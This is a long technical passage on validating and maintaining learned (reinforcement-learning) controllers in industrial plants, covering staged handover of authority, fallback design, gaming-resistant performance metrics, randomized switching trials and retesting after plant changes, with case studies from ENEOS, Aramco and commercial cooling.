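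The project began in August 2020, when JSR owned the plant. Yokogawa (2022) says the team built its simulator from design information, while Control Global says it used actual plant data. Both could be true if engineers built the model from drawings and then tuned it with plant data. *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president, reports that the learning algorithm needed only about 30 trials on the simulator.

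Engineers then replayed past data to see what the controller would have done when problems occurred, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions on live data. If an action was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the team retrained the controller. Three Japanese government bodies summarised the project's criteria in *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* ("Outline of Seven Practical Examples of Reliability Assessment", 2021). The controller's outputs had to stay within the equipment's safe range, and its accuracy and energy saving had to exceed "a certain level", which the document does not specify.

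For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and entered those they accepted. The controller then ran both valves for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks active. Sakura said there was no manual takeover and no off-spec product. None of these accounts mentions an intermediate step in which the controller ran only one valve or made smaller moves, though the six months of manual entry had already shown how the tower responded to many of the controller's choices.

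Chemical Processing gives the only numerical gate, which was at least 30 days entirely under the controller before a scheduled shutdown. A gate like that discourages people from switching the controller off, and operators who feel they have to ask first aren't really free to do so. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

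The tower's operators should be able to switch the controller off without asking anyone. A precautionary switch-off should count towards the gate's limit of four unplanned returns only if the process engineer finds that the DCS would have had to take over anyway.

After the shutdown, a new and more stable version of the controller started work in April 2022. Over the following year, the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C and the feed composition changed daily. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control, but the baseline for that figure needs checking. It also says the same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant during a shutdown. This is hard to reconcile with the introduction of a new version, unless it refers to a different shutdown or means only that the old version would still have worked. The 35 days and the year that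 followed therefore seem to be evidence about two different controllers.

ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023. By the 2026 talk, it had been in use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no model-related problems. That is a strong record for ordinary operation. If serious upsets are as rare in this column as in the invented tower, the chance of at least one was about 5% during the 35-day trial and about 86% over four years. ENEOS may well know how its controller behaves in an upset, and publishing that would help other plants more than another figure for steam.

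### Aramco's Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa has since commissioned several learned controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with a solvent called amine. Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes how the controllers were trained and tested against disturbances on a simulator, then rolled out in steps across subsections of the unit, with the plant's interlocks intact. In preliminary results, the unit used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity.

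Giving controllers authority one section at a time limits the damage that one bad controller can do, but controllers that each work well alone can still disturb one another. On the tower, for example, two controllers might both respond to a low level, one by closing the outlet valve and the other by cutting steam, and together raise the level too far. The team therefore has to repeat its tests each time it adds a controller.

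According to the article, the controllers can adapt to situations outside their training. This claim most needs evidence, but the article includes none from the plant. Neither company has disclosed its numerical criteria for moving from one subsection to the next, whether it aborted any trials, or how the controllers behaved in a real upset. ENEOS hasn't disclosed these details either, apart from the 30-day rule. Readers therefore can't tell whether these trials went smoothly or the companies left out the problems.

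### Checking each action in a twin, or sharing control

Fixed limits ignore the situation, so an outlet opening of 50% may be sensible at one moment and harmful at the next. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, propose checking every action in a digital twin before it reaches the equipment, in their case the cooling system of a data centre. Several learned controllers each suggest an action, and the twin simulates the results. If an action *a* looks unsafe, the software replaces it with the nearest one in the safe set *A*:

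$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a' \in A} \lVert a' - a \rVert$$

It then applies the best remaining action, after an optional check by an expert.

Suppose the tower's team used this method with a rule that the level may not fall faster than half a point a minute. Opening the outlet valve to 50% and the steam valve to 55% would lower the level by 1 point a minute. The nearest permitted settings are 48% for the outlet valve and 51% for the steam valve. The steam valve changes more because each point of steam affects the level twice as much as each point of the outlet valve.

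The weakness is that Zhang and colleagues use the same twin to train the controllers, choose between them and check their actions, so an error in the twin could go undetected at all three stages. In one of Simethy and colleagues' tests, a learned simulator passed most of the unsafe wastewater plans. DCVerse's reported energy saving of up to 4.09% was also calculated in the twin, not measured in the running data centre, and the twin's average error for total cooling power was 1.86%. Some of that error cancels when two strategies run in the same twin, but a real trial is still needed to confirm the saving. On the tower, a check of this kind would be useful in addition to the fixed limits, but not as a replacement for them.

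Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Synergistic Integration of Reinforcement Learning with Conventional Process Control*, combines the two controllers' outputs instead:

$$u = w\,u_{\text{learned}} + (1-w)\,u_{\text{existing}}$$

The weight *w* rises when the learned controller has recently performed better and falls when it gets worse, so conventional control takes over again before performance degrades much. In simulations of a fuel-cell plant, the method reverted to the PID loops when the learned controller met an unknown condition.

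But gradual sharing can hide a bad controller. If the plant in the feedback-data trap example mixed the operators' correction, *u* = −*x*, with the learned controller's, *u* = −5*x*, the plant would be stable up to *w* = 0.75 and unstable beyond that. A trial that stopped at 0.7 would look successful, and the team would discover the problem only when it gave the controller more authority. Waiting for performance to fall before handing back control is also too slow for a loss of feed on the tower.

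A more cautious design avoids the handover. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) uses learning only to find good parameters and leaves a PID controller in charge. In a simulated benchmark, this design performed as well as the best learned controller. Where it works on a real plant, it removes much of the need for the procedures in this section.

### When the fallback takes over at the worst moment

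When the PID loops take over in an upset, the network may have left the valves in a bad position. Suppose the network has just opened the outlet valve to 50% when the base starts to leak 2 points of level a minute. The level falls by 2.5 points a minute and after four minutes reaches 40%, where the DCS hands control to the PID loops. If the level's PID loop has a proportional gain of 2 and an integral gain of 0.1 per minute, how far the level falls depends on where the loop starts.

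| Control during the leak | Lowest level |
|---|---|
| PID loop throughout, with the valve at 40% when the leak starts | 37% |
| Handover at 40%, with the loop starting from its own calculation of 20% open | 36% |
| Handover at 40%, with the loop starting from the valve's current position of 50% | 27% |

A matched start prevents a jump in calm conditions, but during an upset it causes a breach because the loop needs several minutes to undo the network's last command. The DCS should use a matched start only while the level is steady. In an upset, it should let the loop move the valve straight to the loop's own output, so it must store the loop's usual steady output as well as track the valve. The virtual commissioning gate's limit of 2 points of valve movement should likewise apply only to calm handovers.

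*DEPLOY-RL* assumes that the only downside of declining to use a learned controller is the fallback's poorer performance. That is reasonable before the controller starts, but once it is operating the valves, removing it from control during an upset can itself be dangerous.

Lost practice makes this worse where people are the fallback, as at ENEOS. If the controller there is stopped, operators have to adjust two valves by hand. Yokogawa lists as a benefit that experienced operators no longer have to do this around the clock, but after four years some of them may have had little practice. One employee also said that a human cannot operate both valves at once, so the operators may be unable to keep the column in the state the controller left it.

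Operators of the invented tower could switch its controller off for one eight-hour shift a week. Each of the four shift teams would then run the tower on the PID loops 13 times a year, with some manual control during those shifts, and the plant would lose about 5% of any steam saving.

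## Measuring performance on the running plant

The tower runs on its PID loops for one eight-hour shift a week, which gives the team a baseline for the learned controller but too little data to prove a saving. The 12-month review requires steam use of at most 194 kg per tonne of feed, 3% less than before the project. The team therefore has to choose measures that are hard to distort, and find a way to separate the controller's effect from the effects of weather, feed and recent repairs.

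### Six measures and how to game them

| Measure | Definition for the tower | How a poor controller can score well | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time outside limits | Minutes with the level outside 40–60%, as a share of all minutes | The report uses hourly averages | Use readings taken every second and report the worst one |
| Variability | Standard deviation of the base temperature | Someone smooths the signal first, or the controller moves the valve violently | Use raw readings and show valve travel beside them |
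| Valve travel | Sum of all valve movements, up and down | The controller never moves the valve | Show variability beside it |
| Energy per tonne | Steam used, divided by tonnes of feed | The product gets worse, or the next unit does more of the work | Count the purity samples and the next unit's steam |
| Share of time in service | Hours under the learned controller, divided by hours the tower ran | The report counts only hours inside the operating envelope | Divide by all running hours |
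| Operator interventions | Times operators switch the controller off or change its limits or targets | Managers discourage switching off, or the report counts only switch-offs | Count every change in the DCS log |

If the level stays at 35% for ten minutes and at 50% for the rest of the hour, the hourly average is 47.5%, and an engineer who uses only hourly data will not see the excursion. Variability and valve travel need to be interpreted together. A controller that switches the outlet valve between 30% and 50% at every decision moves it 1,920 percentage points a day, while one that never moves the valve has zero travel even if the level varies widely.

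Time in service can also distort the energy figure. Suppose nine-tenths of the feed is easy to separate and needs 195 kg of steam per tonne, and the rest needs 245 kg, for an average of 200 kg. A learned controller that is no better than the PID loops, but hands the difficult feed back to them, will average 195 kg over the hours it runs, an apparent saving of 2.5%. The team should count every hour of a period assigned to the learned controller, including those when the PID loops were in control.

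The boundary of the measurement matters just as much, because a saving inside it can raise costs outside it. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulates a two-zone building during five cold days, with an advanced controller running only one zone. Heating that zone cost $8.34 instead of $10.17, an 18% saving. But the zone was cooler, so it drew heat from its neighbour, where heating cost $1.21 more. The whole building saved 62 cents, or 1.5%. The paper also shows mathematically that if the controlled zone has no contact with the outdoors, none of the apparent saving is real. Similarly, using less steam on the tower may leave more of the light material in the liquid at the base, and the next column would then need extra steam to remove it.

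### The Harris index

A base temperature that varies by 1.7 °C could mean a bad controller or a difficult process. The Harris index tries to separate the two by comparing the actual variance (the square of the standard deviation) with the lowest variance that the loop's delay allows:

$$\eta = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{actual}}}$$

An index of 1 means no feedback controller could reduce the variance further, while an index near 0 means a better one could reduce it a lot.

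The floor exists because a controller can't correct a disturbance until its action affects the measurement. The tower's base temperature starts to respond 4 minutes after the steam valve moves. If the DCS records a reading every 4 minutes, the first reading after a move shows no effect and the second shows some, so the delay is two steps. A disturbance that arrives now therefore affects this reading and the next one whatever the controller does.

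Suppose a random shock *e* with a variance of 1 °C² hits the temperature at every step, and its effect shrinks to 0.8 of its previous size at each later step. The deviation from the setpoint is then

$$y_t = e_t + 0.8\,e_{t-1} + 0.64\,e_{t-2} + 0.512\,e_{t-3} + \dots$$

The shocks are independent, so their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{actual}} = 1 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.64} = 2.78$$

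The best possible controller would cancel everything from the third term onwards. The first two terms remain, which gives

$$\sigma^2_{\text{min}} = 1 + 0.8^2 = 1.64 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta = \frac{1.64}{2.78} = 0.59$$

In degrees, the best controller would reduce the standard deviation from 1.67 to 1.28 °C, or by 23%.

*Assessment of control loop performance* (Harris, 1989) showed that engineers can estimate the floor by fitting a time series to data from routine operation. The feedback-data trap, in which routine data cannot reveal how the valve affects the process, doesn't prevent this because the index requires only the delay and the first few terms of the series. Those terms are the same under any feedback controller, since none can act in time to change them.

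The delay, or dead time, has to be right, however. In this example, assuming a delay of one step would give an index of 0.36, and three steps would give 0.74. Dumont, Kammer and colleagues (2002), in *Control System Performance Monitoring*, review ways to estimate the dead time from operating data, which matters when a plant has hundreds of loops. *A practical approach for large scale controller performance* (2003), from Eastman Chemical, notes that an earlier assessment system required the dead time of every loop.

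The index also has no natural passing score. If the effect of each shock shrank at the same rate without control, a program that never moved the steam valve would also score 0.59. A score of 1 is not the right target for every loop, because the controller with the lowest variance may move its valve violently. Holding the tower's level perfectly still would also pass every change in feed straight to the next unit.

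The index does not account for economics, so a controller that holds the temperature steady but needlessly high can score 1 while wasting steam. It also does not account for limits on the controller. The learned controller may set the steam valve only between 45% and 55% open and acts only every 15 minutes, but the floor is calculated for a controller that can move the valve freely at every reading. Some of the learned controller's shortfall would therefore come from these limits.

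Harris's method assumes a linear process with disturbances that add to the output. A sticking valve violates that assumption, and the cycle it causes can lower the index even if retuning would not cure it. An index calculated from ordinary weeks also doesn't measure how a loop responds to a loss of feed. On the tower, the index is most useful for checking the PID loops before the comparison begins, since a very low score may mean they need retuning first.

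### Comparing with the best conventional control

Suppose a tower uses 220 kg of steam per tonne under manual control, 200 kg with well-tuned PID loops and 194 kg with the learned controller. The learned controller saves 12% compared with manual control but only 3% compared with the PID loops. The PID loops would achieve about three-quarters of the larger saving without machine learning. The 40% steam saving reported for ENEOS Materials was also measured against manual control, although conventional automation had already proved inadequate there.

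A test in an Indiana house shows how much a second comparison can add. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a heat pump with each kind of controller for a month and adjusted the results for the weather.

| Controller | Energy saved compared with a constant temperature setting | 95% confidence interval |
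|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 20.9% | 2.6–38.3% |
| MPC | 18.1% | 4.4–30.9% |

There is no good evidence that learning saved more energy than MPC, because the intervals overlap almost completely. Without the MPC test, a reader could have credited learning with the whole 21%. The learned controller also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, so part of its saving may have come from providing less heat. However, Mulayim and colleagues estimate that it would take less engineering work to install in another house, about six days compared with nine for MPC.

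*Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* describes a field comparison of conventional control, an improved set of written rules and reinforcement learning at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. This design suits a plant with old controls because it separates the benefit of better rules from the benefit of learning.

### Before-and-after comparisons and regression baselines

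The simplest way to attribute a saving to a controller is to compare the months before it started with the months after, as Evonik did for its 6% saving. But the result includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods.

A regression baseline removes some of these effects. Engineers fit a formula for steam use to the old records, with inputs such as feed rate, feed composition and outdoor temperature. They use it to predict how much steam the tower would have used under the PID loops on each later day. If the formula predicts 204 kg per tonne for a cold month and the tower uses 198 kg, the estimated saving is 6 kg, although a comparison with last year's 200 kg would show only 2 kg.

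The formula can't correct for a change that isn't among its inputs. Gilliland's *A Field Evaluation of Cloud-Based Predictive HVAC Control Software* describes an independent test of such software, for which vendors were claiming savings of 10–40%, in a San Diego office building. His firm recorded the power used for heating and cooling during a baseline period of 18 months before installation and for ten months after, and fitted models with 175 components. During the baseline period, the tenants of one of the six floors left and nobody replaced them, so the team had to discard all its 2013 data, roughly eight of the 18 months.

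The models explained about 95% of the variation in power, but their typical error was still 18–20% of average power. Random errors of that size largely cancel over ten months, but an unnoticed empty floor would make every prediction wrong in the same direction.

Many published savings estimates come from weaker comparisons. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling in buildings and judged that 71% used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings. Only 9% gave a confidence interval. The table shows average energy savings in commercial buildings, with longer tests given more weight.

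| Choice of method | Average saving with the stronger method | Average saving with the weaker method |
|---|---|---|
| Measured or simulated baseline | 17% (66 tests) | 23% (14 tests) |
| Whole building or part of it | 13% (26 tests) | 27% (40 tests) |
| At least seven days or fewer | 15% (24 tests) | 41% (4 tests) |

Each row excludes most of the tests classed as doubtful in the row above. The groups contain different buildings, so the methods may not explain the whole difference, and four short tests are a very small sample. Only the difference in the middle row was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the weaker method gave the higher average in every row. Khabbazi and colleagues point out that when the baseline is simulated, the building model's error is often as large as the 10–20% saving it is used to measure. Researchers also tune these models by hand, which can introduce unconscious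 bias.

### Switching controllers at random

A learned controller is software, so the plant can switch it on and off. In a switching test, the plant chooses at random each morning whether the learned controller or the PID loops will run the tower that day. Cold weather, dirty heat exchangers, difficult feed and changes that nobody has noticed then affect both controllers about equally. The operators should not know the schedule far in advance, because they may save a difficult batch of feed for a particular controller.

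*Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* compared random switching with the usual before-and-after analysis, using two years of hourly data from 639 buildings. The change in control was virtual, so the researchers could check both estimates against a known answer. Random switching improved accuracy by a median of 74% and typically took 36 weeks instead of 104. It also did much better when something unrelated to the controls changed, such as the number of people in the building.

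The length of the test depends on how much steam use varies from day to day. If *σ* is that daily spread and *δ* is the saving the team wants to detect, the number of days needed on each controller is

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a saving that really is *δ*. For a 5% saving and a daily spread of 8%,

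$$n = 2 \times 7.84 \times \left(\frac{8}{5}\right)^2 \approx 41$$

The whole test therefore takes about 82 days. Detecting the 3% saving that the tower's final gate requires would take about 112 days on each controller. If correcting each day's figure for feed and weather halves the spread to 4%, 28 days on each would be enough.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the tower's gate for the limited closed loop, which requires an average of at most 202 kg per tonne over 60 days. A daily spread of 8% is 16 kg, so the 60-day average has a typical error of 2.1 kg even if the baseline is exact. A controller that truly uses 200 kg therefore has about a one in six chance of failing, and one that truly uses 204 kg has the same chance of passing.

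**Carry-over.** The state in which one controller leaves the plant can affect the next controller's result. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that this explains the high savings in short tests. A new controller that lets a building cool down uses heat already stored in the walls, which the old controller then has to replace. Suppose the learned controller and the PID loops on the tower both need 200 kg per tonne, but the learned controller draws on stored heat worth 2 kg per tonne on its days and the PID loops replace it on theirs. The logged figures will be 198 and 202 kg per tonne, so the learned controller will appear to save 2% when it saves nothing.

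The usual remedy is to leave out the data from a period after each switch, called a washout. A medical paper, *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023), distinguishes a passive washout, with no treatment, from an active one, in which the next treatment has begun but measurements start only after conditions settle. A running tower always needs a controller, so its washout has to be active. The team can plot steam use against the hours since the last switch to see how long settling takes.

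Hu and Wager (2022) calculated in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* that, without this precaution, carry-over in the systems they studied means that halving the error takes eight times as much data, instead of four times. Leaving out the data from a suitable period after each switch reduces this to only slightly more than four times.

People also carry habits over, and a washout doesn't remove them. The medical paper discusses patients whose behaviour changes after the first treatment. On the tower, operators who see the learned controller meet the purity specification with less steam may start giving the PID loops a lower temperature setpoint. That would benefit the plant but shrink the measured saving, so the team should fix the setpoint rules for both controllers before the test.

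**Slow drift.** If dirt raises steam use by 1% a month, running the PID loops for 41 days and then the learned controller for 41 days puts the learned controller at a disadvantage. Dirt alone will make steam use about 1.4% higher in its period, so a true saving of 5% will look like 3.7%. Choosing the controller at random each day gives both nearly the same average date, so the drift mostly cancels.

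**Correlated days.** A cold spell or a batch of heavy feed lasts for several days, so neighbouring days resemble each other. If each controller is tested in one long run and half of each day's deviation from the average persists into the next, three days give only about as much information as one independent day. Switching controllers at random each day avoids this loss of information, because similar days are often split between the two controllers. Randomising the order of the controllers within each pair of days works even better, because it always compares neighbouring days. The table shows approximately how these choices affect a test for a 5% saving.

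| Design | Days on each controller |
|---|---|
| Random daily switching | 41 |
| Random daily switching, leaving out the first six hours of each day | Up to 54 |
| Random order within each pair of days, with correlated days | 21 |
| Random choice for each whole week, with correlated days | 98 |
| One continuous run on each controller, with correlated days | 120 |

Longer periods lose less time to washouts but provide fewer random assignments. An 82-day test contains 7,872 decisions but only 82 random assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that the number of observations alone is a poor guide to a test's power. An analyst who treats the decisions as independent will get a confidence interval that is far too narrow.

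A randomisation test avoids that mistake. The analyst recalculates the saving for thousands of other schedules that the random draw could have produced. If the controllers were equally good, the real schedule's saving should be typical of these, so a saving larger than 95% of them is evidence of a real effect. When effects carry over from one day to the next, the analyst can't reshuffle the days freely. The paper's method reassigns only longer sections that had the same treatment throughout, and leaves out the start of each.

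The team can try the analysis before the learned controller runs. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) suggests using past or dummy experiments to estimate the size of the effect relative to the noise, then choosing the length of the test. For the tower, an analyst could apply invented schedules to last year's PID records, where any apparent saving must be noise. With 41 independent days on each side and a spread of 8%, about 19 in 20 of these false savings should lie within 3.5% of zero. If many are larger, the real test needs more days.

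### A live test in commercial cooling

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest published example of such a test. Researchers from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested a learned controller on the water-chilling plants of two sites, a university campus and a site with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run.

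The learned controller and Trane's existing rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers left out the two hours after every handover. They sorted the remaining hours into groups by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within each group, and weighted each difference by the time spent in that group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports savings of 9% on the campus and 13% at the mixed site.

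Strict alternation is less robust than a random draw, but it worked reasonably well here because a week has an odd number of days, so each controller got every weekday once a fortnight. Each controller ran for about 45 days over the three months. If energy use varied by 8% from day to day, as on the tower, a test this long could reliably detect a saving of about 5%, so both results are probably too large to be due to chance.

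The comparison was also fair to the existing control, because the engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the test. Luo and colleagues attributed part of the saving to the controller using more power in the cooling towers in some conditions to make colder water, which reduced the chillers' power use by a larger amount.

The saving over a whole year could be lower than the 9% and 13% measured, because the controller saved more in cool weather and at low load, and both tests took place between seasons. The team also retrained the controller every day and fixed software during the trial, and the saving grew over time. The two figures therefore cover successive versions of a controller still under development.

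The learned controller broke operating limits about as often as the existing rules did. Some limits were too tight for either, so the researchers revised them with Trane. That is understandable in research, but in an acceptance test it would mean changing the pass criteria during the trial. The survey classifies the work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### Savings and upsets

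A significant steam saving is not evidence that the controller is safe. The tower's 82-day test will probably include no serious upset, and even a year without a failure would leave a high upper bound on the failure rate, as with shadow mode.

A saving can even make an upset harder to handle. Suppose the learned controller saves 5% of the steam by running the steam valve at 47.5% instead of 50%. It isn't allowed to close the valve below 45%, so it has 2.5 points left to cut instead of 5. If the outlet valve then sticks and the base starts to leak 0.3 points of level a minute, holding the level requires closing the steam valve by 3 points. The controller could have done that from 50% but can't from 47.5%, so the level falls by 3 points an hour until the DCS hands over to a PID loop that can move only the stuck valve. Before accepting the saving, the team should repeat the simulated upsets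 from the valve positions the controller actually uses.

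## Testing again after the plant or the controller changes

The controller received closed-loop authority on a particular tower with particular software, and both keep changing. Dirt builds up in the heat exchanger, a technician replaces a level sensor, a new supplier delivers colder feed, and a DCS update alters the timing of handovers. The team may also retrain the network. Each change makes the signed test results weaker evidence of how the controller will perform.

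*The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) lists fouled heat exchangers, ageing catalysts and less efficient trays among the reasons controllers that work well at commissioning later get worse. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) adds another reason, a change in the delay between moving a valve and seeing the effect, which may require engineers to redesign an MPC, not just refit its model.

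A changed delay would affect the tower too. Suppose maintenance staff move the base thermometer, and the dead time grows from 4 to 12 minutes. Opening the steam valve by 2 points still eventually raises the temperature by 3 °C. But at the next decision, 15 minutes later, the reading has risen by only 0.4 °C instead of 1.3 °C. A network trained on the old delay will probably add more steam and overshoot.

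### How long conventional controllers stay in use

According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, a quarter of MPC applications typically fail within months of commissioning. Another 40% fail within about three years, when support is inadequate and nobody monitors them. A further 25% keep delivering reduced benefits, and only 10%, with both support and online monitoring, deliver more than at the start. The article gives no data source for these figures, and its author was chief technical officer of Matrikon, which sold monitoring software.

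Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) says plants switch off about 65% of advanced control projects in the second and third years if nobody regularly maintains the models. It cites the Oil & Gas Journal article as one of three sources, and that article's first two groups also add up to 65%, so the two figures may be a single estimate. Mipac's *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing* cites McKinsey as saying that fewer than 10% of installed systems are active or properly optimised in some industrial companies, though these could be only the worst few.

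Oil & Gas Journal also reports average uptimes of 86% in a Shell survey and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. These figures are hard to reconcile with a 65% failure rate, unless the surveyed companies maintained their controllers well or left abandoned ones out of the average. The rate of decline is therefore uncertain, though practitioners agree that decline is a common problem.

A controller can also have high uptime while doing almost nothing. In *Switching off* (Boder), a consultant with 39 years' experience describes a refinery where operators gradually tightened nearly every limit until the optimiser had no room to work, and someone eventually switched it off. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. If the tower's operators narrowed the outlet valve's range from 30–50% to 39–41%, the learned controller could be in service all year and still save nothing.

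Fouling, sticking valves, tightened limits and departing engineers will also affect a learned controller. Repairs may be harder, because an engineer can replace one faulty relationship in an MPC model, while retraining a network can change its response everywhere. The ENEOS Materials controller is an encouraging exception, but its owners kept working on new versions. Buyers should therefore expect to pay for maintenance, and Control Global recommends including recalibration costs in the original business case.

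### Controllers that keep learning

Test results for a frozen controller stay valid as long as the plant doesn't change, because the controller keeps the same network weights until someone installs a new version. A continually learning controller changes its own weights in service, so by the next day it may differ from the version that passed the tests.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a controller should never stop learning if it still receives a reward signal and its surroundings are too complex to learn fully in advance. Equipment wears, goals change and new situations arise, so a fixed controller gets worse until someone retrains it. They acknowledge the objection that engineers can test a fixed controller more thoroughly, but reply that fixed controllers either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, which has its own risks. They also recommend continual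 validation and a fallback.

Their argument is stronger for their main examples than for a chemical plant. Cursor's code-completion system handles over 400 million requests a day, and a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of a programmer's time. The tower's controller would need more than 11,000 years to make that many decisions. Detecting a 5% steam saving also takes 82 days, so there would be no quick way to tell a good update from a bad one. Because serious upsets are rare, months of learning from ordinary operation could overwrite what the network had learned about them, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) warn about this in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, and adapt their controller only when its performance has measurably changed.

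Some controllers keep changing, so there is no fixed version to accept. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026), the software for 14 gates between the sea and a Danish fjord starts learning a new strategy on a digital twin whenever a new forecast arrives. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) advertises a controller with a plant model that updates at regular intervals and a reward that operators can change at any time, even after training.

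If a controller learns in batches, the team can accept the update procedure: the data it uses, the tests each version must pass and the method for restoring the old version. On a simulator 1,000 times faster than real time, the tower's 500 upsets take two hours and the simulated year takes about nine more, so the team could repeat the first gate even for nightly versions, but not the 60 days of limited closed-loop operation. Suppose one new version in ten is bad and the automatic tests catch 95% of those. About two bad versions a year would still reach the valves with nightly updates, compared with about one every 17 years with monthly updates.

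If the weights change at every decision, 15 minutes is too short for those tests. The team can then accept only the protections around the controller, assuming the controller will send the worst command the DCS permits. A frozen network with occasional, fully tested replacements is the better choice for the tower.

### Which tests to repeat

The table gives possible rules for the tower. The durations are invented.

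| Change | Where the controller returns | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The heat exchanger fouls, or staff clean it | It stays in closed loop if it passes on an updated simulator; otherwise, simulation | Steam-valve step response; regression scenarios with the new heat transfer |
| A technician fits an identical sensor | Site acceptance test, then one day in shadow mode | Scaling at three points; frozen-signal alarm; every shutdown that uses the sensor |
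| The new sensor is of another type or in another place | Simulation, then virtual commissioning and 7 days in shadow mode | Delay and noise in the simulator; regression scenarios; signal tests |
| Staff replace a valve or the trays | Simulation, then step 1 of the authority schedule | Step responses; worst-action review; all simulated upsets |
| The feed leaves the tested range | Simulation, while the PID loops run the tower | Upsets with the new feed; 7 days in shadow mode on that feed; step 5 of the schedule |
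| Engineers retrain the network | Simulation, then 30 days in shadow mode and step 1 | Regression scenarios; new upsets; matching outputs on the training computer and the plant's server |
| Engineers add an input or output, or widen a limit | Simulation, then every later stage | Everything, including the hazard review |
| The vendor updates the DCS | Virtual commissioning | The six fault tests; 72-hour run; live tests of safeguards and shutdowns |
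| Engineers retune the PID loops | Simulation | Upsets that end in a handover; live return to automatic |

A retrained network can skip advisory mode if its proposals look much like the old version's and the operators' screen is unchanged. After a maintenance shutdown, several rows may apply at once, and the controller should then return to the earliest stage they list. The PID loops should first run the tower for a few days so that the team can find faults in the new equipment before adding the network.

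Someone has to notice the change. The DCS can help by blocking the learned controller from being switched on if either one's version number differs from the signed list.

The team should also keep the old network. Yokogawa quotes ENEOS plant staff who were building a new model and planned to return to the current one if it didn't work. This is sound as long as the plant hasn't changed in the meantime. If staff replaced a valve during the same shutdown, the old network hasn't been tested with the new valve either.

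### A fixed set of scenarios

Regression tests check whether a new version still handles what the old one could. The tower's team could keep 100 scenarios: the worst form of each known upset, a few quiet days, and every failure found in a search, in a trial or while running the plant. For each scenario, they would need to save the starting state, the random noise and the last accepted version's result.

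A new network can pass a scenario and still perform worse than the old one. If the lowest level after a partial loss of feed falls from 38% with the old network to 32% with the new one, both networks pass, but three-quarters of the margin above 30% has gone. An engineer should review any scenario that loses more than 2 points of margin. If the simulator has also changed, the team should run both networks on both versions of it to tell whether the network or the simulator caused the difference.

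A fixed set of test scenarios becomes less reliable as the team reuses it to choose between networks. Suppose every retrained network fails in 2% of all possible upsets. Each network then has a 13% chance of passing all 100 scenarios in a set. If the team trains 20 networks whose failures are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one will pass, even though none is better than the rest. The chosen network should therefore also have to pass unseen upsets, as at the first gate.

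The scenarios also need to cover the plant's future condition. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (Rebello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated unit that separates methane from carbon dioxide with a material that traps one of the gases. A neural network predicted the unit's performance, and an optimiser used those predictions to choose operating settings. The researchers retrained the network as the material lost half its capacity. When the training data was spread across the remaining decline, the optimiser chose settings that broke the unit's limits. Training on data from the final condition kept methane purity above 92.4% once the unit had settled, but this method requires knowing the final condition in advance. The tower's team could run its scenarios with the exchanger clean, as dirty as it is today, and as dirty as they expect it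 to get before the next cleaning.

### Signals that call for a retest

Many changes happen too slowly for anyone to record them, and alarms may not detect them. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025) describes a learned controller that adjusted a real particle accelerator. In one test, beam losses rose gradually overnight without triggering any protective interlock. About 30 minutes of retraining the next day brought the losses back to almost zero.

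The tower's team could watch the simulator's prediction error, the share of readings outside the network's training range, and the number of times operators switch the controller off or tighten its limits. The second measure has a precedent in a worked example from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, about a controller from ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks. The controller must report when it is outside its trained range, and the developers must limit how often it wrongly reports that it is inside.

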